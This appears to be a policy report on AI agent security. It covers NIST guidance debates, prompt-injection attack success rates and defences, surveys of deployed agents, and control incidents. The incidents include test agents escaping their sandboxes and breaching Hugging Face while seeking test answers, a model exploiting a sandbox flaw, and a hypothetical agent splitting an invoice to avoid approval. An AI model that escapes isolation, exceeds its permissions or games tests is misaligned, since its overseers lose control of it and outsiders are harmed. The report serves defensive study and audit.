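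NIST has since started on the definition. In October, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) introduced the term "SI control incident" for an event in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker instructed, and that compromise the operator's explicit or implicit limits. The calendar message would probably qualify if the operator had withheld email access on purpose and the consequences were serious. The mistaken deletion might not, because the agent was trying to follow an instruction and bypassed no safeguard. The practices are voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) describes an update to SP 800-61 itself as future work.

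### Flexible guidance or minimum requirements

Trade associations mostly wanted voluntary guidance that sets outcomes and leaves the methods to companies. TechNet argued that rigid mandates could "freeze security approaches in place" before anyone knows which work best, and that companies would then comply with static checklists instead of measuring their security.

Anthropic's data on its coding agent give this argument some support. Experienced users are about twice as likely as new users to let the agent proceed without approving each action, but they also interrupt it more often. A rule requiring approval for every action would not have matched how experienced users supervise the agent, though it might have seemed sensible in advance. But the data come from one company's customers and do not show whether users' interruptions would stop an attack.

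Mallah made the best case for firmer requirements. Limiting permissions and logging actions are mature techniques that companies have been slow to apply to agents, so there is little reason to wait for further experiments. Companies also have an incentive to pass their own tests and keep quiet about failures. Mallah therefore wanted independent assessment, minimum standards for federal purchases, and mandatory incident reports above a certain scale or capability level.

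Academic computing researchers took a position somewhere between these. Greenstadt, Taufer and colleagues (2026) wrote *CRA and CCC's Response to the Notice of Request for Information* on behalf of the Computing Research Association, which represents more than 270 research organisations. The Computing Community Consortium, which helped with the filing, says it encourages NIST to create incentives for companies to design security in from the start.

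Both sides cite aviation. TechNet and CCIA admire its move towards rules that specify safe results rather than particular designs, while Mallah admires its mandatory incident reports and independent investigations. But aviation's performance-based rules are still binding, so they are a poor precedent for voluntary compliance, though a good one for letting companies choose their methods.

Outcome-based guidance also depends on measuring outcomes, and TechNet itself calls evaluation one of the most underdeveloped areas of agent security. Auditors can already verify an agent's permissions, but they have no agreed test for its robustness against prompt injection. It would therefore make sense to set minimum requirements for permissions, logs and shutdown now, and to stay flexible about model training and monitoring until better tests exist. TechNet might not object much to the content of these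 requirements, since its own suggested objectives include least privilege, auditable actions and effective rollback. It would object to making them compulsory, though NIST could not do that on its own.

### One architecture or several

Naming a single architecture would help agents from different companies work together. If a supplier's billing agent uses one kind of credential and the customer's accounting system accepts only another, the two cannot work together securely, even if each follows good practice. TechNet complained that incompatible identity systems already raise costs and complicate investigations. A complete design would also help companies without security architects, because they could copy it.

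Anthropic replied that browsing agents, coding agents and teams of agents need different protections, and that it is too early to prescribe how agents should interact with each other. The bank groups asked for examples, including some for transactions with other parties' agents, but did not want "a single implementation approach".

Many filers also had a commercial interest in what NIST decides. Okta sells identity services. GoDaddy, which registers internet domain names, proposed a naming system for agents based on domains. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has a sound engineering reason for preferring virtual machines to containers, since containers share the core of the host's operating system. But if NIST adopted one company's design, everyone else would have to make their products fit it, and Wallsten and Lam warn that the design's owner could gain a lasting advantage.

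They do not think companies have captured the process so far, because the filers work on many different parts of agent systems and no part is concentrated enough for one firm to dominate it. They give no market-share figures to support this.

Small developers may struggle with whatever NIST chooses. ACT, a trade association for app developers, warned against guidance that assumes developers have the resources of a giant cloud company. TechNet warned at length about "pay to play" identity schemes, in which costly certificates or private registries would shut out start-ups and open-source projects. Anthropic called open standards "a competition policy tool" and objected to intermediaries that might block or charge agents that identify themselves. Anthropic has its own stake, since its agents need access to other people's websites, and some website owners may be glad to have an intermediary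 block agents. Wallsten and Lam are wrong to say that only ACT raised competition directly.

Making the standard voluntary might not remove these worries. Wallsten and Lam expect courts to treat a NIST standard as a benchmark for reasonable care, and government buyers and insurers to require it. If the invoice agent paid a thief and the unpaid supplier sued, the supplier's lawyer could ask why the company had no enforcement point when NIST recommended one. The company's insurer might have asked the same question before selling it a policy.

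Wallsten and Lam cite no case in which this has happened with agents, but general cybersecurity has a precedent. CCIA notes that NIST's voluntary Cybersecurity Framework aligns with how the Federal Trade Commission enforces consumer protection law on data security. CCIA uses this alignment to argue that new laws may be unnecessary, but the alignment also suggests how voluntary guidance can acquire legal weight. TechNet and CCIA oppose mandates, but both want the government to favour secure products when it buys software, which would speed up this process.

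NIST could reduce the risk by specifying what each part of an architecture must do and then testing several ways of doing it, as it did with its 19 zero trust examples. Booth and colleagues describe the NCCoE's reference designs as modular and open, which should let companies replace one product with another. The designs use commercially available technology, so vendors that can afford to take part may still have an advantage. Whether a small company has to buy new software may depend on how NIST words the requirement. The permissions in an ordinary accounting package might be enough if the requirement is that software outside the model block changes to suppliers' bank details, but the company may have to buy a dedicated policy engine if NIST requires every company to run one.

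## What controlled attacks on agents show about each defence

Any safeguards NIST recommends will need evidence that they work, and the most direct evidence comes from experiments in which testers attack an agent and count their successes. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal under stated conditions. The rate depends heavily on those conditions. For Claude Opus 4.5, a model Anthropic released in late 2025, the rate was 0.5% in one experiment and 63% in another, mainly because the second used stronger attacks and allowed a hundred tries.

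### The hijacking tests of January 2025

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports an early government experiment. It was first published in January 2025, when the centre was still the US AI Safety Institute. The paper uses "hijacking" to mean an indirect prompt injection that gets an agent to do something harmful. The testers used AgentDojo, which simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a Slack channel and a bank. In each scenario, an agent working on a legitimate task comes across text meant to give it a different one. The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was among the models most resistant to hijacking at the time.

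The strongest attack already in AgentDojo succeeded 11% of the time. The testers then worked with the UK AI Security Institute, the government's AI testing body, to write new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on some of the workspace tasks and measured them on others, so that tuning to specific tasks would not inflate the result. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, though they weren't designed for them.

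CAISI also looked at five harmful tasks separately. The average success rate rose from 57% on the first try to 80% after 25 tries. If every attack had the same independent 57% chance on each try, 25 tries would almost always have been enough, so some attacks must have kept failing while others worked almost immediately. The average also combined outcomes of very different severity, such as sending a stranger a harmless email and downloading and running a malicious program.

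These numbers come from tests of a model that is now two years old, so they are not a reliable estimate of the risk from a current one. The jump from 11% to 81% is still a good reason not to rely on old attack collections, because later experiments have found the same thing.

### A competition with 464 attackers

In late 2025, the security company Gray Swan ran a three-week public competition with the UK institute, CAISI and several AI developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 8,648 of 271,588 distinct attempts against 13 models succeeded, or about 3.2%. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* confirms that participants found at least one successful attack against every model.

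The scenarios covered agents that call tools, agents that write code, and agents that operate a screen with a mouse and keyboard. The participant controlled one piece of text that the agent would read, such as an email. To win, the participant usually had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and show no sign of it in its final reply to the user.

Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%) and most often against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%). Participants still succeeded at least once against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios counted in the results, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Successful attacks continued at a roughly steady pace against every model, so more time would probably have produced more of them.

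These rates count only attacks that were also concealed, so a company should assume that harmful actions are more common. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and roughly half of those also passed the concealment test. For Opus 4.5, the published breakdown implies harmful actions in about 2% of attempts, four times the headline rate. A company that has paid a thief has lost the money even if the agent's summary reveals the theft. A finance employee who read only the agent's summaries would have missed thousands of concealed attacks, so human reviewers need to see the action itself.

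Unlike most real attackers, participants in the competition could read the whole conversation before writing their attack and knew the exact action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the attack success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. They did not test attackers who can adjust their approach over several exchanges. Most of the models also ran with extended reasoning switched off, which may have made some of them easier to fool.

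After the competition, the organisers replayed 2,679 successful attacks against all 13 models and two others. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked against the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked against Opus 4.5. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models.

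This suggests, more directly than the experiments with programming errors, that a single text may mislead both an agent and a monitor running on a different model. The replays also suggest that the choice of monitor matters. A monitor that is much harder to fool than the agent should catch many attacks that the agent falls for, while a weaker monitor would add little against an attacker who can fool the agent. The competition tested models only as agents, though, and a model may behave differently when its job is to look for attacks.

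Choosing the most capable model does not reliably improve resistance to attack. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak correlation between a model's score on hard science questions and its resistance, and with 13 models the correlation could easily have been due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar science scores, but attacks on Gemini succeeded nearly twice as often.

### When attackers know the defence

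The competition measured the models themselves. A company can add defences to a model, and their designers often report that almost no attacks get through. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve such defences separately and let the attackers adapt to each one. Some of the defences were meant to stop prompt injection, and others were meant to stop users from getting forbidden answers. The attackers were automated search programs, models trained to attack, and more than 500 people in an online competition.

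| Defence against prompt injection | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off trusted text with special symbols | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Screen text with a separate classifier | Above 90% |
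| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate classifier | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Against the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, the attack success rate had been as low as 1% for the two prompting methods and 2% for MetaSecAlign. Stopping these known attacks was little evidence that the defences would stop new ones. When the researchers compared automated search with human attackers on a subset of scenarios, the search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time. A company that relies only on an automated scanner could therefore miss weaknesses that people would find.

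The researchers followed the original test for each defence where they could, so the conditions differ and the table doesn't rank the defences. They wanted to know whether a defence could fail, not how much work that would take, so they gave the attacker generous resources, including the classifier's confidence score after each attempt. A thief who just sends the invoice company three emails wouldn't get that feedback, but could get it by buying the same filter and practising at home. Nasr and colleagues still consider classifiers worth having against unsophisticated attacks, as long as nobody treats them as the main protection.

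All the defences in the table depend on how a model responds to the hostile text, and none puts a fixed limit on what the agent's tools can do. The study is therefore strong evidence against relying on models to stop these attacks, but it doesn't test fixed limits on tools.

### CaMeL and the price of separation

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents one version of that alternative, called CaMeL. A planning model sees only the user's request and writes a fixed plan in advance, as a short program. A separate model without tools reads the untrusted material. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks the data, and checks a set of policies before each tool call.

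In the invoice agent, the hidden line in the PDF could still corrupt the amount, but it could not add a step that changes the bank details, because the model that writes the steps never reads that line.

CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo with what its designers call provable security, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, so the defence reduced the number of completed tasks by about one-twelfth. The protection comes from the structure of the system, so an attacker can't get around it by finding better wording.

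The security in that result covers only what the policies forbid, and somebody has to write those policies correctly. The result also probably understates how much usefulness agents would lose in many real jobs, because, as Xiang and colleagues pointed out, few of AgentDojo's tasks require a change of plan. An agent that processes standard invoices might lose very little from having its steps fixed in advance, but a coding agent could lose a great deal.

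### Results from 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, has the most detailed recent figures. One set comes from a benchmark that Gray Swan built from 1,804 attacks in later rounds of its competition and ran itself. Against Fable 5.1, a single attack succeeded 0.1% of the time, and an attacker with 15 tries succeeded 1.0%. With 15 tries, attackers succeeded 9.2% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most of the others.

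Older figures on repeated tries were much worse. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a Gray Swan benchmark in which a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time against Opus 4.5, rising to 33.6% with ten tries and 63% with a hundred. The same model's 0.5% rate in the competition included participants' failed early drafts. VentureBeat reported that in February 2026, attacks on Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface succeeded in 78.6% of cases by the 200th attempt, and in 57.1% with safeguards on. In September's test of that kind, with 200 attempts per scenario, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in two of 14 scenarios. The attacks may not have been identical, but the improvement is too large to dismiss.

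In coding tests, the attack success rate depends on the attacker. Gray Swan trains its automated attacker, Shade, on the same 40 coding scenarios it uses for the test. Anthropic reports that one version of Shade succeeded in 2.7% of attempts against Claude Opus 5. A newer version, trained for longer on more varied attacks, succeeded in 90.9% of attempts against the same model in the same scenarios. Anthropic considers this a far greater advantage than a real attacker would have, which is fair, since real attackers rarely get to practise on the target's exact task. But the jump is similar to the one from 11% to 81%, on a model released well over a year later.

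Most of the old percentages are out of date, and current models resist familiar attacks far better. The old lesson about unfamiliar attacks still holds. Even the newest figures go out of date quickly. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), for example, announced an upgrade on 9 November. Some earlier published figures were also mislabelled. Gray Swan found that runs of several Claude models marked "without thinking" had used extended reasoning, and corrected them in the September card.

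Buyers still have trouble comparing developers on prompt injection. In June, VentureBeat found that Anthropic had published injection results for four kinds of agent, with repeated attempts for some of them. OpenAI had published a single score for one kind, based on known attacks, and Google had published none. In August, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 rarely failed when the attack came directly through the chat, but failed more often when it came through tools and outside content. A company choosing a model for an invoice agent needs the failure rate for attacks through tools and outside content. If a developer hasn't published that figure, the company should not take its absence as evidence that the model is either strong or weak.

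### Adding and removing layers

A company would most like to know what each layer contributes to a complete system. The cleanest test is to attack the full system, then switch off one layer at a time and attack again, letting the attackers adapt each time. None of these experiments does that for a whole set of layers. Anthropic came closest when it ran the newer Shade attacker with its "probes" off and on, and left the rest of the system in place. The probes inspect the results of tool calls for injected instructions before the model acts on them. These are the results for models with extended reasoning on.

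| Model | Success without probes | Success with probes | Scenarios beaten despite probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.9% | 18.2% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.9% | 12.8% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.9% | 34.1% | 39 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.5% | 15.8% | 35 of 40 |

The probes cut successful attempts by a factor of five for Opus 5 but barely reduced them for Sonnet 5. The few attacks that fool Sonnet 5 may be the same ones the probes miss, as would happen if the two defences shared a weakness. The probes may also work less well with that model. Either way, a supplier's detection rate measured on one system is a poor guide to how much protection the product will add to another.

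The last column matters to anyone facing a persistent attacker. Given 200 attempts at each scenario, Shade still got through at least once in nearly every one. The probes made attacks take more effort and gave defenders more failed attempts to notice, but they blocked few routes completely.

When a request to Fable 5.1 looks like dangerous cyber security work, a classifier hands it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the same test, about 64% of requests went to Opus 4.8, and without probes every successful attack on Fable 5.1 came through that route. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. Fable 5.1 might not have resisted the others, though, since the classifier may have diverted the most dangerous ones. The result shows that testers need to attack the product as customers use it, including any fallback model, because a safeguard against dangerous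 cyber security work had changed which model faced the attacks.

For agents that use a web browser, Anthropic tested two layers together, the probes and a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 29 times in 1,100 attempts with neither layer, and never with both. Anthropic argues that an attacker would have to defeat each layer independently. This is plausible because one layer examines what comes in and the other what goes out, but the experiment can't confirm it without results for each layer alone. The test also used attacks that had worked on an earlier model, and nobody had tuned them to beat this combination.

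Nasr and colleagues mention that their attacks also got past several classifiers stacked together, but their main results are for single defences. CaMeL combines separated models, data tracking and policies, so its overall score does not show how much each one contributes. These experiments give no success rate for the other layers that protect the invoice agent, such as short-lived credentials, a finance employee's approval, logs and rollback. The concealed attacks in the competition provide only indirect evidence about approval.

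The tests also cover a narrow range of attacks. Kim and colleagues list six ways to attack an agent: indirect injection, false data, tampered tools, direct injection by a user, poisoned models and poisoned memory. Nearly all the figures above for agents concern indirect injection. A company can't use them to judge whether its agent would detect a compromised currency converter or a false note saved to its memory last month.

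Sandboxes need a different kind of test because the agent itself may try to escape. Anthropic reports that an external tester saw Fable 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the severity as low, but the incident suggests that companies should design isolation on the assumption that an agent can exploit such flaws itself.

Tests of complete products may become more common. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes a three-week Gray Swan bounty, sponsored by Reflection and other developers, for attacks on production agent harnesses. Successful attacks on these harnesses would reveal more about a deployed agent than attacks on a bare model do, especially if the organisers record which layer each attack got past.

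### How to read a clean result

A test with no successful attacks is easy to overrate. Suppose that each attempt has the same chance *p* of success and that the attempts are independent. The chance that *n* attempts all fail is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that a clean test leaves reasonably open, set this equal to 0.05 and solve for *p*:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n when n is large

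If a test of 300 attempts records no successful attacks, we can say with 95% confidence that the true success rate is below about 1%. At a true rate of 1%, a test of that size would still record no successes about one time in twenty. An attacker who sent a hundred malicious invoices at that rate would have a 63% chance of getting at least one through.

| Independent attempts, none successful | Highest plausible success rate (95% confidence) |
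|---|---|
| 110 | 2.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,100 | 0.27% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |

Repeated attempts in a test may not be independent. In Anthropic's browser test, no attack succeeded in 1,100 attempts, ten in each of 110 scenarios. If an attack that fails once in a scenario tends to keep failing there, the other nine attempts add little information, and the sensible upper limit on the success rate lies somewhere between 0.27% and 2.7%. The hijacking tests and the Opus 4.5 results both suggest that repeated attempts are related in this way. If each attempt against Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance of success, a hundred attempts would have produced at least one success 99% of the time, rather than the 63% observed.

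The calculation's other limitation is that it applies only to the kind of attack tested, however large the sample. VentureBeat reported that Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a coding environment in February. Taken at face value, that puts the success rate below 1.5%, but it doesn't show how the model would fare against an attacker as strong as the one Gray Swan had trained by September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings".

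A company learns more from a test in which no attack succeeds when the defence being tested is a fixed rule, because testers can bypass the model and send the forbidden request directly to the accounting system from the agent's account. Their time is then better spent looking for other routes to the supplier's record than sending another thousand emails.

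## What deployed agents and reported incidents show

Surveys of deployed agents and reports of real incidents provide evidence of which defences companies build into their products and what happens when those defences fail in use. Laboratory attacks do not show this, because they measure only the defences that researchers choose to test. However, both the surveys and the incident reports depend on what companies choose to disclose.

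### What thirty agents disclose

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 agents, chosen from 95 candidates, as they stood on 31 December 2025. To qualify, an agent had to work with little supervision, make at least three tool calls by itself, change things on a computer and cope with loosely worded tasks. It also had to be a public, general-purpose product that people could use without programming, and it had to be prominent, for example because its developer was worth at least $1 billion. The index covers 12 chat applications, 5 browser agents and 13 platforms for automating office work.

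The invoice agent would not qualify because it does only one job, but a company could build it on one of those office platforms. Six of the 30 products can start work in response to an event, such as an incoming email, and finish without a person taking part.

The researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent from public material and did not test the agents. Eight of the fields covered safety, evaluation and social impact. The researchers found no information for 135 of the 240 entries in those fields, or 56%. The share was highest for the office platforms, at 66%.

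| What the researchers looked for | Agents with it documented, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| A bug bounty or a policy for reporting vulnerabilities | 18 |
| A sandbox or virtual machine | 9 |
| Defences against prompt injection | 7 |
| A safety report on the agent itself, not only its model | 4 |
| Testing by a third party | 3 |

These figures cover only documented safeguards. Staufer and colleagues wrote "None found" where they found no public information and "None" where they had confirmed an absence. Nine agents have a documented sandbox, but some of the other 21 may have one too. Some developers may keep such details private, and others may never have written them down. The researchers gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

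A buyer should ask the supplier about any blank, though some are easy to fill by testing the product. Four of the products work autonomously but have no documented way to stop them, and a customer could find out in a few minutes whether they can be stopped by starting a harmless task and trying to end it. A sandbox is harder to check from outside, so the buyer may have to ask for evidence of it in the contract.

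Disclosure can also reassure readers too much. HubSpot's Breeze agents have several compliance certifications, and an outside firm has tried to break into the product. Staufer and colleagues found no published methods or results from that test. They note that office platforms mostly define safety as compliance and data security, neither of which shows whether an agent would obey a hidden instruction in a PDF.

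Nearly all the indexed agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. A company could buy an invoice agent from one supplier and a monitoring agent from another, and both could run on the same model.

### Defences in six open-source agents

Outsiders can inspect an open-source agent's code, which makes it easier to establish that a defence is missing. Kim and colleagues examined three coding agents (Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenHands) and three web agents (Browser Use, Nanobrowser and Skyvern). The table shows how many of them have at least partial support for each defence.

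| Defence | Coding agents, out of 3 | Web agents, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Filters on what the agent reads | 0 | 3 |
| Limits on the actions it proposes | 3 | 3 |
| Access control | 1 | 0 |
| Human approval | 3 | 0 |
| Separated privileges | 1 | 1 |
| Protection of passwords and keys | 0 | 3 |
| Monitoring | 3 | 3 |
| Tracking of untrusted data | 0 | 0 |
| A separate identity for the agent | 0 | 0 |

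The coding agents mostly restrict actions and ask a person for approval, while the web agents filter what they read and hide passwords from the model. Each group lacks a safeguard the other has. A web agent that can make purchases would clearly benefit from human approval, and a coding agent that reads web pages could use an input filter.

Codex runs shell commands in a sandbox by default, but some security layers exist only if the customer adds them. Users of Gemini CLI and OpenHands, for example, are advised to put the whole agent in a container, which takes effort to set up. An auditor who knows only which product a company uses therefore cannot tell whether the agent is isolated.

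Kim and colleagues counted a defence as fully supported if it was automatic and broad, even if it made mistakes, so the table gives little indication of how strong each defence is. All six products were also still changing. The two empty rows are still informative because they match two of the gaps in NIST's guidance.

### Logs without alarms

All six agents log their actions, but Kim and colleagues found that none automatically checks the logs for suspicious patterns, so a person has to read them afterwards. In the larger index, 12 of the 30 products offered no usage monitoring or only told customers when they reached a usage limit.

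In March 2026, NIST published AI 800-4, a report on the challenges of monitoring deployed AI. Kim and colleagues describe several difficulties in monitoring agents. Whether an action is harmful can depend on its context. Fixed detection rules miss new attacks, while detectors that learn slow the agent down and can be fooled. More detailed logs make detection easier but take up more storage and expose more private data.

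A log that looks complete might let investigators reconstruct an incident, but it does not show that anyone would notice one. An auditor could test this by using the invoice agent's account to attempt a forbidden change to a dummy supplier, then timing how long a person takes to respond.

The log may also have gaps, as in the test Chu cited, and reading it will not show what is missing. To find gaps, the auditor could pick 50 payments from the accounting system and look for each one in the agent's log.

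### Openings for outside attackers

Comet, Perplexity's browser agent, had one of the highest levels of autonomy in the index. It carried out tasks without asking for approval, and users could not easily intervene. In 2025, security researchers found that it could treat text on a malicious web page as commands, and that attackers could use a web address to extract data from connected services. Staufer and colleagues found no documented sandbox or third-party testing for it. ChatGPT Agent asked for approval before sensitive steps such as checkout. Such approval could stop a fraudulent purchase but might not prevent data theft.

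Kim and colleagues studied five vulnerabilities in AutoGPT, a popular open-source agent. In three, instructions in outside content could lead the agent to damage files or run harmful commands. In a fourth, a web page could falsify what the operator saw on screen and trick them into approving something dangerous.

The developers made configuration files read-only, restricted where the agent could write and filtered its output. Kim and colleagues object that these patches limit the consequences of an attack but leave the agent as likely as before to follow injected instructions. Limiting the consequences first seems right to me, given how badly model-based defences did against adaptive attackers. But each patch blocks only one route of attack, and the patch for harmful commands was still incomplete.

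These cases show that outsiders could have attacked the agents, but not that anything was stolen. Attackers also use their own AI agents. In December, Eddy (2026) reported in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* that CISA had found intrusions across government and critical infrastructure. Such attacks test an organisation's general security, whether or not it has deployed an agent.

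### The Hugging Face breach

The best documented incident of 2026 occurred in July, while OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents, mostly running on one unreleased model, left the test environment with no outside attacker involved. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research network and into Hugging Face, largely in search of answers to the test.

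Isolation failed first. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but their sandboxes all relied on one internal service. Agents misused that service and could then reach each other and the internet.

Detection was slow even though people had seen early signs. An internal team noticed unauthorised messages and internet access in late May. After an outage in early July, the staff who responded did not know how significant those observations were. They repaired the service and restarted the tests, and by 8 July the agents had regained access. By 11 July the agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI's alert came on 19 July, eight days after that and 54 days after the first recorded internet access. Hugging Face had already announced a breach on 16 July.

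IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasizes the response, and the dates support that reading. Stopping the tests in May and investigating might have prevented the breach, as might a better sandbox.

The system-level guardrails that OpenAI uses in production were missing, and OpenAI says in its technical report that they would have detected the behaviour as unsafe. This is plausible, but the company responsible is judging with hindsight. The report also concludes that controls for prevention, detection and mitigation have to be independent of one another. In this incident, a shared service undermined the isolation of many sandboxes at once.

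OpenAI quarantined the model, delayed some training, tightened its sandboxes and expanded its monitoring. It reported that its customers' data was unaffected, but the agents had obtained a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face.

Hugging Face went to the police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible for the attack, according to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026). When its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. The staff switched to an open-weight model on their own infrastructure. A company that expects to use AI in an investigation should check beforehand that its chosen model will analyse malicious code.

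### Other escapes and the European response

Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Google and Meta also reported escapes, according to CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026). Cybersecurity experts told the publication that the test environments used that summer had neither adequate technical controls nor outside tools to monitor what the models accessed.

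An invoice agent is unlikely to behave like the escaped OpenAI agents, which had been told to exploit software, had reduced safeguards and used enormous amounts of computation on tasks that may have had no solution. Alspach (2026) accepts in *Why Rogue AI Agents Are A Wake-Up Call For Security Teams* that the cases may not apply broadly to businesses that do not test such models. The failures to isolate the agents and respond to the incidents are more general. In an ordinary company, several agents may also share one service, and one team may see a warning that another needs.

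The European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information in October. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the Commission's AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or be delayed until January. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reports that the Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the replies.

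Fines under the EU AI Act could reach 3% of a company's yearly sales, but the Act may not apply, because it exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat the incidents as failures to assess risk during internal research. If that argument fails, the Act may not cover some of the most serious agent incidents so far.

### Ten practices and a new definition

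In the United States, NIST, NSA and CISA responded in October with ten voluntary practices in five stages:

- **Prepare:** build technical controls, and get staff and the organisation ready to respond.
- **Detect:** monitor for unexpected activity, and test and protect the monitors.
- **Respond:** collect and keep evidence, and stop the activity.
- **Recover:** verify and strengthen containment before restarting the agents.
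- **Report:** coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and inform the public.

The recovery practice addresses OpenAI's early July mistake most directly. The preparation advice is for organisations to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently, and to set severity scores and run drills in advance. This is stricter than much of the earlier guidance.

The agencies also encourage companies to work with independent auditors. Congressional testimony from METR, a research organisation that helped to investigate the Hugging Face breach, supports this advice. Its president said that leading developers rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor models under test, CyberScoop reports.

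The agencies define a control incident as an agent significantly breaching its operator's limits without anyone instructing it to. A near-miss is an event that fell short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Suppose the invoice agent splits a large bill to avoid needing a manager's signature. That could be a control incident if the sum is significant, or a near-miss if a fixed rule blocks the second payment. If the agent changes bank details because an attacker hid an instruction in a PDF, the event is neither, because the agent was following the attacker's instruction.

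Older definitions of an incident treat a computer system or its information as the target, so the split invoice fits them poorly. In May, *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) matched NIST's working definition to cases in which AI is the victim or target, whereas in a control incident the AI system is the source. When an agent splits an invoice, nobody has stolen data or broken in, so a security team might reasonably record no incident.

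Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor quoted in Stokel-Walker's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (2026), said the OpenAI agent had not "gone rogue", since it was cheating to complete its assigned task. The agencies' definition can accommodate this, because it depends on whether anyone directed the particular action.

A company may not know who directed an agent's action until the investigation is nearly over. A changed bank record looks the same whether the cause was a prompt injection, a stolen token or a shortcut the agent took on its own. It would therefore make sense to report all three through one channel and categorize them later.

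Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the practices leave victims "dangerously exposed". The criticism is partly fair. The agencies ask developers to coordinate with affected parties and set up channels for outside reports, but this advice is voluntary and helps victims only if developers follow it. A self-check from SANS, a security training organisation, is more useful to potential victims. Companies can use it to check whether their response plan covers a breach caused by a vendor's internal test, including whom to call, what to request and what they owe their own customers.

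### What incident reports leave out

An incident becomes public only if somebody notices it, recognises that an agent was responsible, and decides or is forced to disclose it. OpenAI's late alert shows how easily the first step can fail. Disclosure can fail too, and *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* (Collins, 2026) describes another case that became public only after a delay. According to CyberScoop, many researchers at AI companies think that hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have occurred over the summer. That is a guess, but nobody has the records to rule it out.

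Counting incident reports is a poor way to compare products, because a product with none may be secure, little used or badly monitored. Staufer and colleagues found known incidents or security concerns for eight of the 30 agents they studied. These include Claude Code, the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, and Manus, which tied for the least.

Incident reports also don't show how often a defence worked. If the invoice company's rule blocks 20 fraudulent changes of bank details in a year but the 21st succeeds, only the 21st appears in a report. Without the number of attempts, nobody can tell whether the rule stopped 95% of attacks or almost none. Shared near-miss reports would reveal some of the blocked attacks, but only if companies also recorded attacks by outsiders, which the agencies' definition of a near-miss leaves out.

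## A checklist for design, deployment and audit, applied to one agent

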